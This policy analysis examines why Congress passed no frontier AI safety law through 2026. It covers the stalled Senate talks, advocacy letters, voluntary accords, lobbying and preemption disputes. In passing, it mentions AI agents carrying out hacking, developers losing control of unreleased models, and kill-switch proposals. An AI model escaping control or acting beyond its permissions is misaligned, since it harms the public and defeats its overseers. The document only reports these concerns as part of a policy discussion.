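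The apparent consensus lasted about a day. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, was not in the talks and posted her concerns on X. On 11 September, Gold (2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Four days later, Cantwell told the Senate that the country needed strong federal standards and independent testing. She opposed a light-touch law, and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was too weak. Even with the votes of all 53 Republicans, the bill would have needed seven from the Democratic side, and Cantwell could make those harder to win.

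Thune didn't sound confident either, telling reporters on 15 September that the bill was the "right approach" but that he would have to see "if it gets any traction". Several senators said Republicans had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day. The next morning Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, judged that Congress had almost no chance left to act before the midterm elections.

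Other senators were promoting their own ideas. John Kennedy planned to seek unanimous consent on 16 September for a bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control. Lieu and Moran's House bill would instead let the government order a shutdown. Kennedy told Everett and Gold that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election and probably in the lame-duck session too. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley was still pressing for his testing bill. *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that none of the three proposals had a timetable for a vote.

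### What the unpublished draft would have done

The terms of the draft became public only through two Senate aides, a lobbyist and another person familiar with the talks, who spoke to Reuters. They said the bill would have covered only models with the most advanced capabilities. Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that had such models.

These developers would have had a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The senators were also considering letting the Secretary of Commerce ask a developer for proof that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could have blocked the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could have challenged this in federal court. The draft would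 also have overridden state AI laws.

Suppose a developer's own tests suggest that its next model could help someone grow a dangerous virus. The Secretary asks for proof of reasonable care, and the developer sends its test results and a description of its safeguards. If officials find these unconvincing, they block the release and the developer sues. The developer would have to show that it had been careful, even if no one had proved the model dangerous. In 2023, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio had asked for a stricter rule, under which developers would have to show that the system itself was safe.

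If the final bill had kept these powers, it would have been stricter than the main bills already before Congress. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let a company release its model whatever the test results, as long as it cooperated with testing, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary act only against an imminent catastrophic risk. But the negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have. The reports mention no deadline for a decision, and without one the Secretary could have delayed a model for months by asking for more proof.

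A "reasonable steps" standard can become stricter as safety methods improve, without another vote in Congress. But courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what other companies in the industry do, though they don't have to. With only three companies in the field, the developers would have supplied most of the evidence of industry practice.

The senators argued most about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar said any agreement had to require developers to verify and test their models with government experts. The FRONTIER Act gives much of that work to private auditors, and a weaker law could have left it with the developers.

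It was also unclear which catastrophes the bill would cover. Cruz mentioned only biological and nuclear threats. A bill limited to those would have left out loss of control, as Romney's 2024 bill did, and would not have covered the hacking by AI agents that had alarmed Congress over the summer. The aides' phrase, "catastrophic risks", was broad enough to include both.

### The coalition letter of 16 September

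Twenty organisations and five individuals tried to influence the bill by writing to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer. ARI (2026) published the letter. The safety groups that signed included Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Future of Life Institute, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Secure AI Project. Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, Public Citizen and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, also signed. The individuals included Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind that state's frontier AI law. ControlAI and the AI Policy Network did not sign.

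Many of these groups had worked together in 2025 to save state AI laws, when they talked mostly about children, artists and consumers. This time they all signed a statement that the most advanced systems present "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They also agreed on what a law should contain, which the 2025 coalition had not needed to do because it was only trying to defeat a bill.

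The coalition's main demand was that Congress empower "the government, not AI companies, to set mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". The reported duty of care would have been binding, and officials could have enforced it by blocking releases. But each developer would have decided how to meet the duty, and officials would have judged afterwards whether it had done enough, whereas the coalition wanted the government to write the rules beforehand. The senators could have met most of this demand by telling the Commerce Department to publish detailed standards for reasonable care.

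The draft was tougher than the letter in one respect, because it included a power to block releases, which the signatories had not specifically requested. They may have thought that enforceable standards implied such a power, or they may have left it out to keep the coalition broad.

The coalition also wanted mandatory independent audits and more examination of models before developers deployed them "both internally and externally". The government testers Klobuchar insisted on would have met much of this demand if Cruz and Thune had accepted them. But the reported blocking power applied to releases, so a company might still have been able to run a dangerous model on its own servers to write code or do research.

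The letter's signatories asked for a strong federal minimum that states could exceed, while the draft would have overridden state laws. California had just enacted a law under which the state will designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, as IAPP reported. A broad federal override might have cancelled that law before those assessments began.

Groups giving feedback on the unpublished draft bill could not easily criticise it clause by clause in public without risking their access, which may be why the letter asked for "any AI regulatory framework" to meet its conditions and did not mention the draft. The signatories called their demands a minimum but did not threaten to oppose a bill that fell short. They also named no regulator, compute threshold or penalty, so a sponsor could have claimed to meet the demands with a fairly weak bill.

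The letter gave Democrats outside the talks a short list to judge the draft by. Cantwell had already made two of its three arguments, and the letter showed her that 20 organisations agreed. There is no good evidence that the letter changed the draft or caused the talks to fail.

### Johnson, Trump and self-regulation

House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected the case for a law. He told reporters on 15 September that the industry's fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He said the companies "can self-police, they can self-regulate", and should slow down if they wanted to. He would not accept a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its edge to China.

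The argument about China is a serious objection to a general pause like the one Sanders wanted, but a much weaker objection to the Senate draft, which would have stopped only particular models.

Self-regulation would work only if companies were willing to slow down while their competitors carried on. David Evan Harris had told senators in 2024 that a company under pressure tries only to be a little more responsible than its worst competitor. OpenAI was asking for mandatory national requirements, and Lehane wrote that the company would help build global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". A company can say this to look responsible, but supporting a shared rule also makes commercial sense because the rule would slow its rivals too.

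In its letter, the coalition complained that companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models. This was another reason to doubt Johnson's approach, because customers and competitors cannot punish a company for carelessness if it can hide its accidents.

President Trump went further than Johnson, calling the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy" on social media. He wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. He was partly right about the power, since his Commerce Department had used export controls in June to force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. But relying on that power requires a president who takes the danger seriously, and Trump was telling the public that it did not exist.

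Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina, a Republican who was about to retire, disagreed with him and objected to the word "hoax". Tillis wanted the industry to start something like the Manhattan Project to work out how to regulate itself. In his view, Congress could then turn some of the results into law, with consequences for companies that broke the rules.

### The standstill and the White House accord

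On 29 September Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill, so "any markup would have to be during a lame duck", which frustrated him. Neither senator had announced that the talks were over.

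The same day, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, whose commitments are voluntary. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, and the accord is unrelated to ControlAI's proposed ban on superintelligence. An executive order that day directed federal agencies to use the term this way too, though it left the legal definition unchanged, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter.

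The White House set deadlines for those commitments on 3 December, Reuters reported. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies could pick auditors before knowing exactly what the auditors will have to check.

Two weeks before the signing, safety groups had written in the coalition's letter that recent voluntary promises of transparency were "a step forward" but would reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". The accord is open to the same complaint, because the companies choose the auditors and no statute penalises a company that abandons the arrangement or ignores an auditor's findings.

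A voluntary accord could still help bring about a law. ARI's *The path for federal frontier AI governance* argues that there is no independent private market for checking frontier models yet, so the government must do the checking at first and gradually hand it over to approved firms. Six large customers could help such a market grow. Their auditors would learn which checks are practical, and Congress could then make those checks compulsory, much as Tillis had suggested.

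The accord could just as easily become a reason not to pass a law. Johnson can point to six companies with safety teams and outside auditors as proof that self-regulation works, at least until one of them has another serious accident. The Senate draft would have overridden state laws, but a voluntary agreement cannot, so the groups have less to fear from the accord on that issue.

### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

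Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January 2027. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) says AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, although Representative Bill Foster told Politico that it was one of the top issues for voters in his Illinois district.

The result changes who can block a bill in committee or keep it off the floor. Thune will no longer control the Senate's schedule, and Cruz will lose his committee chair. Cantwell, whom the three negotiators had left out, is next in line for that chair. In October she published her own framework for "catastrophic" risks from AI, Law360 reported. Groups that want independent testing, and don't want weak federal rules to override state laws, will have a much easier time with her than with Cruz.

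But Democrats will need some Republican votes in the Senate to reach 60, and Trump can veto whatever passes. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, argued that this favours light-touch regulation, since the administration has said it wants nothing heavier. Cato would prefer that outcome anyway, but neither party is close to the majorities it would need to override a veto.

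The election also changed the incentives for a deal in the lame-duck session. Republicans could expect worse terms after January, while Democrats and safety groups had less reason to accept preemption in return for a law that year. Congress had passed no frontier AI bill by early December. Most of the visible work was on new proposals, which their sponsors will have to introduce or reintroduce in January:

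| Proposal | Legal force | Who checks the models | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klobuchar–Cruz–Thune draft, as reported in September | Binding, with a power to block releases | Disputed | Overridden |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Auditors that the companies hire | Unaffected |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Binding, with civil penalties and emergency powers | Government evaluators inside the companies | States can go further |
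| Revised FRONTIER Act | Binding | Licensed private organisations | States can go further |
| MONITOR Act | Binding, with approval before release | Licensed private organisations | States can go further |

Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, had called for urgent AI rules on the day of the coalition letter, warning that "we cannot wait for disaster to strike", according to Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026). Two months later he, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published their outline of the SAFE AI Act. The act would require developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents. The government could fine developers that broke the rules and, in an emergency, stop a model that posed what Jacobs called "a serious and immediate danger".

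Rep. Sara Jacobs called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office, which is nearly what the coalition had asked for in September. Maloy, a Utah Republican, liked the bill partly because it "leaves room for Utah and other states to set safeguards of their own". Her reason matters for the 2027 votes because a Republican who cares about state authority can support a federal minimum without giving anything up, but might have opposed the Senate draft.

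Beyer said the three sponsors were still asking experts and "safety leaders" for advice on the text and were working with the committees that would handle it. The sponsors published a discussion draft on 2 December, only 13 days after the outline, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. That left little time to use comments on the outline, but the draft is open for comment. The three House members have already got further than Blumenthal and Hawley, who never turned their 2023 framework into a full bill.

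Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would let states keep stronger laws. Roll Call reported in September that some safety advocates and Democrats still disliked the July version because it would preempt state laws. The change should help with Democrats, but the bill could lose support among Republicans who had accepted federal rules mainly to get a single national standard.

Safety groups have another reason to look closely at the bill. The July text, like the June draft, would let a model pass if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Act section by section* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office. Trahan said in September that her bill should "just be the start". She also wanted the Commerce Department to handle AI safety in public, whereas national security agencies largely handle the existing pre-release review.

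Some Democrats want a new committee as well as a new law. Foster and Ted Lieu are leading a plan for a House select committee on AI with subpoena power. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, is reportedly open to it, as IAPP noted, but Democrats on the committees that already oversee AI may not want to share their authority. John Hickenlooper has proposed a select committee in the Senate.

Select committees usually investigate and report. Most cannot send a bill to the floor, but they can build expertise and demand evidence. In September Hawley sent Sam Altman 16 questions about the attack on Hugging Face, with a deadline of 1 October. A company can refuse to answer a senator's letter, but a subpoena would legally require it to respond.

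## Why no comprehensive federal law has passed

Nearly all bills in Congress fail, so the failure of any one frontier AI bill needs little explanation. Members introduced 16,202 bills in 2023 and 2024, the sum of the yearly totals in the Congressional Record's *Final Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2024) and *Final Resume of Congressional Activity* (2026). The National Archives' *118th Congress* lists 274 laws enacted in that time, about 1.7% of the number of bills. The 118th Congress was the least productive since at least the 1980s, according to Axios' *The 118th Congress passed the fewest bills in decades* (2024). The current Congress has also been slow, enacting only 34 laws in the first eight months of 2026, according to the Congressional Record's *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026).

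If a dozen frontier AI bills each had an independent 1.7% chance of passing, the chance that none passed would be about 81% (0.983 to the power of 12).

Bills that get past committee are much more likely to become law. Of the Senate bills that got that far in 2017 and 2018, 24% became law on their own and another 7% as part of other laws, according to the Center for Effective Lawmaking (2024). The Thune–Klobuchar bill and the Future of AI Innovation Act both reached that stage in 2024. At those rates, the chance of both failing was a little under half, but the actual chance was higher because they reached the full Senate with two weeks left. The centre also found that the number of such bills passing inside larger packages rose from 36 in 2017–18 to 102 in 2021–22. The 1.7% figure therefore understates how often a proposal succeeds, and a place in a must-pass bill was a realistic hope.

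### What research on lobbying finds

Political scientists have found that lobbyists who want change usually lose. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues drew a random sample of organisations from federal lobbying reports, weighted towards the busiest, and asked a lobbyist at each which issue they had dealt with most recently. This gave them 98 issues, from trade with China to Medicaid payments for social workers in nursing homes. Most earlier research had looked at well-known fights or at bills close to passing, which makes lobbying look more effective than it is. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002, and followed each issue for about four years.

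Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten of the issues after two years, or on six in ten after four. The researchers counted new regulations and small grants as changes, so a comprehensive law would be less likely than a change of any kind. It is therefore typical that safety groups have so far lobbied Congress for about three and a half years without winning a comprehensive law.

Defending existing policy predicted a side's success better than its money did. But when policy did change within four years, large changes were more than twice as common as modest ones, so a long stalemate doesn't mean that an eventual law will be weak.

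These findings are more than 20 years old, and Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues, in *Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, have gone back to the same issues to see whether they still hold. They also describe lobbying in general, and can't show what stopped frontier AI bills in particular. Two earlier defeats are more useful for that:

- The 2024 bills to put the AI Safety Institute into law had large companies, safety groups and members of both parties behind them, but neither got a floor vote.
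- The 2025 moratorium on state AI laws had the White House and some of the same companies behind it. It needed only a simple majority in the Senate and lost by 99 votes to 1.

Company opposition and quarrels among supporters can hardly explain the first defeat, and the 60-vote rule can't explain the second.

### The 60-vote rule and divided committees

No frontier AI bill has got far enough in the Senate to be filibustered, so the 60-vote rule is not the main obstacle. It does affect bills earlier, when sponsors decide what to put in them and whom they have to satisfy. The rule gave Maria Cantwell influence over the September 2026 talks, although she was not in them. It also helped safety groups in the 2025 fight over the defence bill.

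Sponsors of frontier AI bills have mostly won support from both parties, but that was clearly not enough to pass the bills. Romney's 2024 bill, the whistleblower bill, the Hawley–Blumenthal testing bill and the FRONTIER Act each had at least one co-sponsor from each party. The same was true of about 70% of the bills enacted in one recent Congress, according to Quorum data that Claremont McKenna College cites.

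Committees have been a more direct obstacle. The whistleblower bill, for example, was still in committee more than a year after its introduction. But the main AI bills of 2024 also failed, even though committees had approved them.

### The president and House leaders

The most visible explanation for 2026 is opposition from President Trump, who called the danger a hoax, and House Speaker Johnson, who said companies could regulate themselves. But this is only part of the explanation, because no frontier bill became law before 2025 either. Bills got further then, when President Biden was issuing safety rules of his own and Schumer controlled the Senate's schedule.

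Johnson fits the record better than Trump as an explanation for the lack of a law, because Johnson has been Speaker since October 2023. House leaders never brought the 2024 AI Safety Institute bill to the floor, although no committee member was recorded as voting against it. Why they didn't is not on record, and they may have had other priorities. In September 2026, Johnson gave his reasons publicly.

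Presidents can push for laws as well as block them. Baumgartner and colleagues found that allies in government, especially the president, mattered much more than money. No president has made a comprehensive frontier AI law a priority. Biden relied on an executive order, and Trump has wanted to preempt state laws and keep federal rules light.

Elections also make leaders reluctant to act. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist at Monument Advocacy, told Bloomberg Government that in a midterm year there is less appetite for sweeping bills that might look like a victory for the other side (*AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*). This may have hurt the September talks, but it can't explain why Congress didn't act in 2025, when there was no midterm.

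### Preemption as the price of a federal law

Since 2025, most Republican leaders have wanted any federal AI law to override, or preempt, state laws. House majority leader Steve Scalise said that this was "going to be the foundation of anything we do", according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026). Most Democrats and safety groups refuse to give up state laws for weak federal rules. The June 2026 draft and the September talks both stalled when the two sides tried to agree on preemption, as one would expect if this disagreement is what blocks a law.

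Members of both parties have long wanted a federal privacy law, but according to R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), they could not agree on preemption or on who should be liable. R Street expected the same disputes to hold up AI bills.

The disagreement over preemption is narrower than it sounds. Ted Lieu told CNBC that there was bipartisan disapproval of "preempting with nothing", which leaves room for preemption that comes with federal rules. Carson called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach. The Institute for Law and AI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* likewise argued after the 2025 defeat that a new moratorium would have a realistic chance of passing only if it included real federal rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought the case for federal rules was strongest for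 model development, where safety groups also most want them. Congress could set strong national rules for development and leave most other AI laws to the states.

Preemption cannot explain the failure of the Romney bill and the AI Safety Institute bills before 2025, because Republican leaders had not yet made it a condition. The testing and whistleblower bills of 2025 also stalled, though neither depended on a deal over state laws. Preemption may have affected them indirectly, because a chair who wants it has a reason to hold back smaller bills until he can get it.

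### Company lobbying

Companies have far more lobbyists than safety groups do. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 of the 13,699 federal lobbyists, or 26%, worked on AI in 2025, up from 11% in 2022. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the lobbyist-client pairings on AI. The US Chamber of Commerce had 91 lobbyists on AI, Microsoft 63 and Meta 55.

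Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that this surge has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their numbers don't show that. They counted anyone who mentioned AI, data centres or self-driving vehicles in a single lobbying filing during the year, even if that person worked almost entirely on taxes. Many of the clients were hospitals, banks or media companies with no stake in frontier models. The count also doesn't record what anyone asked for, so it includes people who lobbied for stricter rules. It leaves out people who described their work in other terms, such as "energy infrastructure".

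The spending figures are just as hard to interpret. Bloomberg Government estimates that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. Some of that money paid for other work, because a filing that covers several subjects does not split the fee between them. The estimate also leaves out companies' in-house lobbyists. One of the big spenders was the Recording Industry Association of America, which wants to protect musicians' copyright from AI companies.

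Figures for individual companies come from Fortune (2026) for the first quarter and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) for the second:

| Company | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $7.1 million | $5.99 million |
| Google (all of Alphabet in the first quarter) | $4.13 million | $3.57 million |
| Anthropic | $1.56 million | Nearly $2 million |
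| OpenAI | $1.02 million | $1.2 million |

Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in half a year, compared with $3.1 million in all of 2025. These totals cover everything the companies lobbied on. In the second quarter, Anthropic lobbied on export controls, military procurement and health care as well as AI safety standards, and Meta lobbied on children's safety and energy.

Not all of this lobbying opposed safety rules. Anthropic has supported some, including the 2024 House bill on the AI Safety Institute. In September 2026, OpenAI asked Congress for a frontier AI law, but wanted it to override state laws. Even so, Meta alone spent about $13 million in six months, far more than safety groups spend.

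The bills that companies endorsed in 2024 did not pass, and the moratorium they wanted did not survive, which suggests that companies don't usually get their way. This fits the finding by Baumgartner and colleagues that a side's resources are only weakly related to its success, partly because rich groups tend to face other rich groups. Companies could still have helped prevent a comprehensive law, because they find it much easier to block a law than to pass one. A company that likes the existing rules needs only one reluctant committee chair or congressional leader to keep them in place.

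Lobbyists may also have influence that doesn't show up in votes. Moore (2026) reports in *AI Boom on K Street* that academics have argued that AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits as education for congressional offices. A company could weaken a draft this way without publicly opposing the bill. Nobody publishes a record of such edits, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

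### Election spending

AI companies and their executives have also put money into elections through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. The two dominant networks are Leading the Future and Public First. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president and the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards.

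AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a count cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). A large share went to a Democratic primary lost by Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind that state's frontier AI law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him.

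Micah Lasher, who beat Bores, also campaigned on AI safety, although members of Congress might still have seen Bores's defeat as a warning not to regulate AI. In the general election, the most Leading the Future spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina who also lost. The industry had become cautious by then. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

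The cryptocurrency industry had more success. CNBC notes that it spent about $200 million on the 2024 elections, and that Congress then passed a stablecoin law it wanted. The industry mostly agreed on its goals, while the AI networks spent heavily against each other.

The main problem with this explanation is timing. Leading the Future started in August 2025, after the 2024 bills had expired, and the candidates it helped elect don't take office until January 2027. Its money could have affected bills in 2026 only by making sitting members afraid it would spend against them, and there is little evidence that it did.

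### Disagreement among supporters and lack of time

People who want AI regulation often want different laws. Tanglis and O'Grady call for separate rules for each sector and protection for workers and children, while safety groups mostly want rules for the developers of frontier models. This division hurt the June 2026 draft, which many civil-society groups rejected.

Disagreement among members of Congress probably did more to prevent a law than disagreement among advocacy groups. The AI Safety Institute bills had united support from the groups and still failed. By September 2026 Public Citizen and the main safety groups had signed the same demands, but the Senate talks still stalled. Several senators were promoting their own bills that month, and a senator who preferred one bill had less reason to compromise on another.

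Staff have little time to sort out these differences, and the House met on only 113 days in the first eight months of 2026. This lack of time would explain why detailed bills move slowly and why members prefer subjects they already know.

By late 2026 Congress was paying a great deal of attention to frontier AI, but it still had not acted. Attention seems to matter less than advocates hope. Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no relationship between how prominent an issue was and whether policy changed, with a correlation of 0.04 after two years and 0.11 after four, where 1 is a perfect match. Lack of time probably mattered most for the Senate bills of 2024, which left committee very late.

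### Objections on the merits

Some members may have opposed these bills because they thought them bad policy. One common objection is that Congress can't yet know what to require. Londono warned in the Washington Examiner against rigid rules that could smother AI "before its benefits are fully understood". In testimony to a House committee, Thierer contrasted Europe's "regulate-first" approach with America's "try-first" one. The objection is a good argument against writing particular benchmark scores into law, as the Center for AI Policy proposed in 2024.

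This argument is weaker against bills that let standards develop, such as Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill. CSIS found that nearly all state, European and industry frameworks already call for developers to publish a safety plan, assess a model's dangers and take steps to reduce them. Congress could require the same without deciding now which tests a model must pass.

A second objection is that regulation would let China catch up. Whether a law like the Center for AI Policy's 2025 bill would do so depends on how long it delays each model. Short delays do not add up from one model to the next, because developers can train the next model while they wait for approval of the last. A firm deadline for reviews would reduce the risk of long delays.

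Others say that existing law is enough. NetChoice, a technology trade association, argued that many harms people could cause with AI, such as cyber theft, are already illegal, and that the government should give law enforcement the means to deal with them. That works for ordinary crimes, but punishment afterwards is a poor remedy for a disaster that kills thousands of people. Laws against hacking or murder mainly target the person who commits the crime, and they don't require a developer to find out beforehand whether its model could help.

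CSIS found that the strictest state bills had failed while more modest ones had become law, so objections to heavy regulation probably do affect the result. But Congress had modest bills too and passed none of them. California, New York and Illinois each had a Democratic governor and legislature, so one party could pass a frontier AI law without votes from the other. This suggests that divided government and the Senate's rules also kept Congress from passing one.

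### What the TAKE IT DOWN Act had

Congress did pass one notable AI law in this period, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It is the only enacted law on Steptoe's selective tracker. The act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated fakes, and gives websites 48 hours to remove such images after a victim asks.

The Senate passed the act by unanimous consent, and the House passed it by 409 votes to 2. Its Senate sponsors were Cruz and Klobuchar, whose talks on frontier AI stalled sixteen months after Trump signed the act. The bill went through Cruz's committee and Johnson's House while staff were no less busy than usual, so Congress can overcome these obstacles when its leaders want a bill to pass.

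The act had several advantages over frontier bills. Victims of the conduct it punishes, many of them teenagers, could tell members what had happened to them, whereas frontier bills are mostly about disasters that have not happened. Almost nobody defends that conduct. Congress could leave policing websites to the Federal Trade Commission instead of creating a new regulator, and did not have to decide which models were dangerous. Melania Trump campaigned for the bill, and large companies including Meta supported it. The act also left state laws in place, so Republican leaders do not always insist on preemption.

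A narrow scope was not enough by itself to get a bill passed. Grassley's whistleblower bill is also narrow, has sponsors from both parties and would cost the government little, but it had no president behind it and went to another senator's committee. Tech Policy Press (2026) reported that the Senate passed another bill on intimate images in January 2026, after an outcry over pictures made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and that the bill then had to wait for the House. Because the TAKE IT DOWN Act had so many advantages, its success can't show which of them a frontier bill needs most.

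### Ranking the explanations

The best-supported explanation is that a few people control what Congress votes on, and too few of them wanted a frontier AI law. This explains why none of the main bills reached a floor vote in either chamber during either Congress. It also fits the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which passed easily once leaders and the president were in favour. The explanation is more convincing because most bills fail, and leaders can stop one just by spending their time on something else.

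Preemption ranks second among the explanations. It best explains the failure to agree on a broad bill in 2026, but it does not explain anything before 2025. The Senate's 60-vote rule ranks third because it shaped the negotiations but never defeated a frontier bill in a vote. Objections on the merits rank fourth. They help explain why licensing made so little progress, but not why Congress also did not finish much weaker bills.

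Company lobbying ranks below these causes because the companies lost their clearest public fight and could not pass the bills they endorsed. It might rank higher if more were known about private meetings. Lack of staff time and disagreement among supporters hindered some bills, but others failed without these problems. Election spending ranks last because most of it came too late.

Some of these explanations can't be separated. Preemption blocked a deal partly because Republicans, who wanted to override state laws, needed Democratic votes to reach 60 in the Senate. Without the 60-vote rule, they might have passed a weak federal law with broad preemption, which many safety groups would have considered worse than no law.

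It is also hard to separate leaders' opposition from their objections on the merits and from company lobbying. Companies have for years made the same arguments about innovation and China that Johnson makes. He may have learned them from lobbyists or believed them anyway. He did not change his mind when OpenAI asked for a law in September, which suggests that he was not simply following the industry. But OpenAI is only one company, and its president was funding Leading the Future at the same time.
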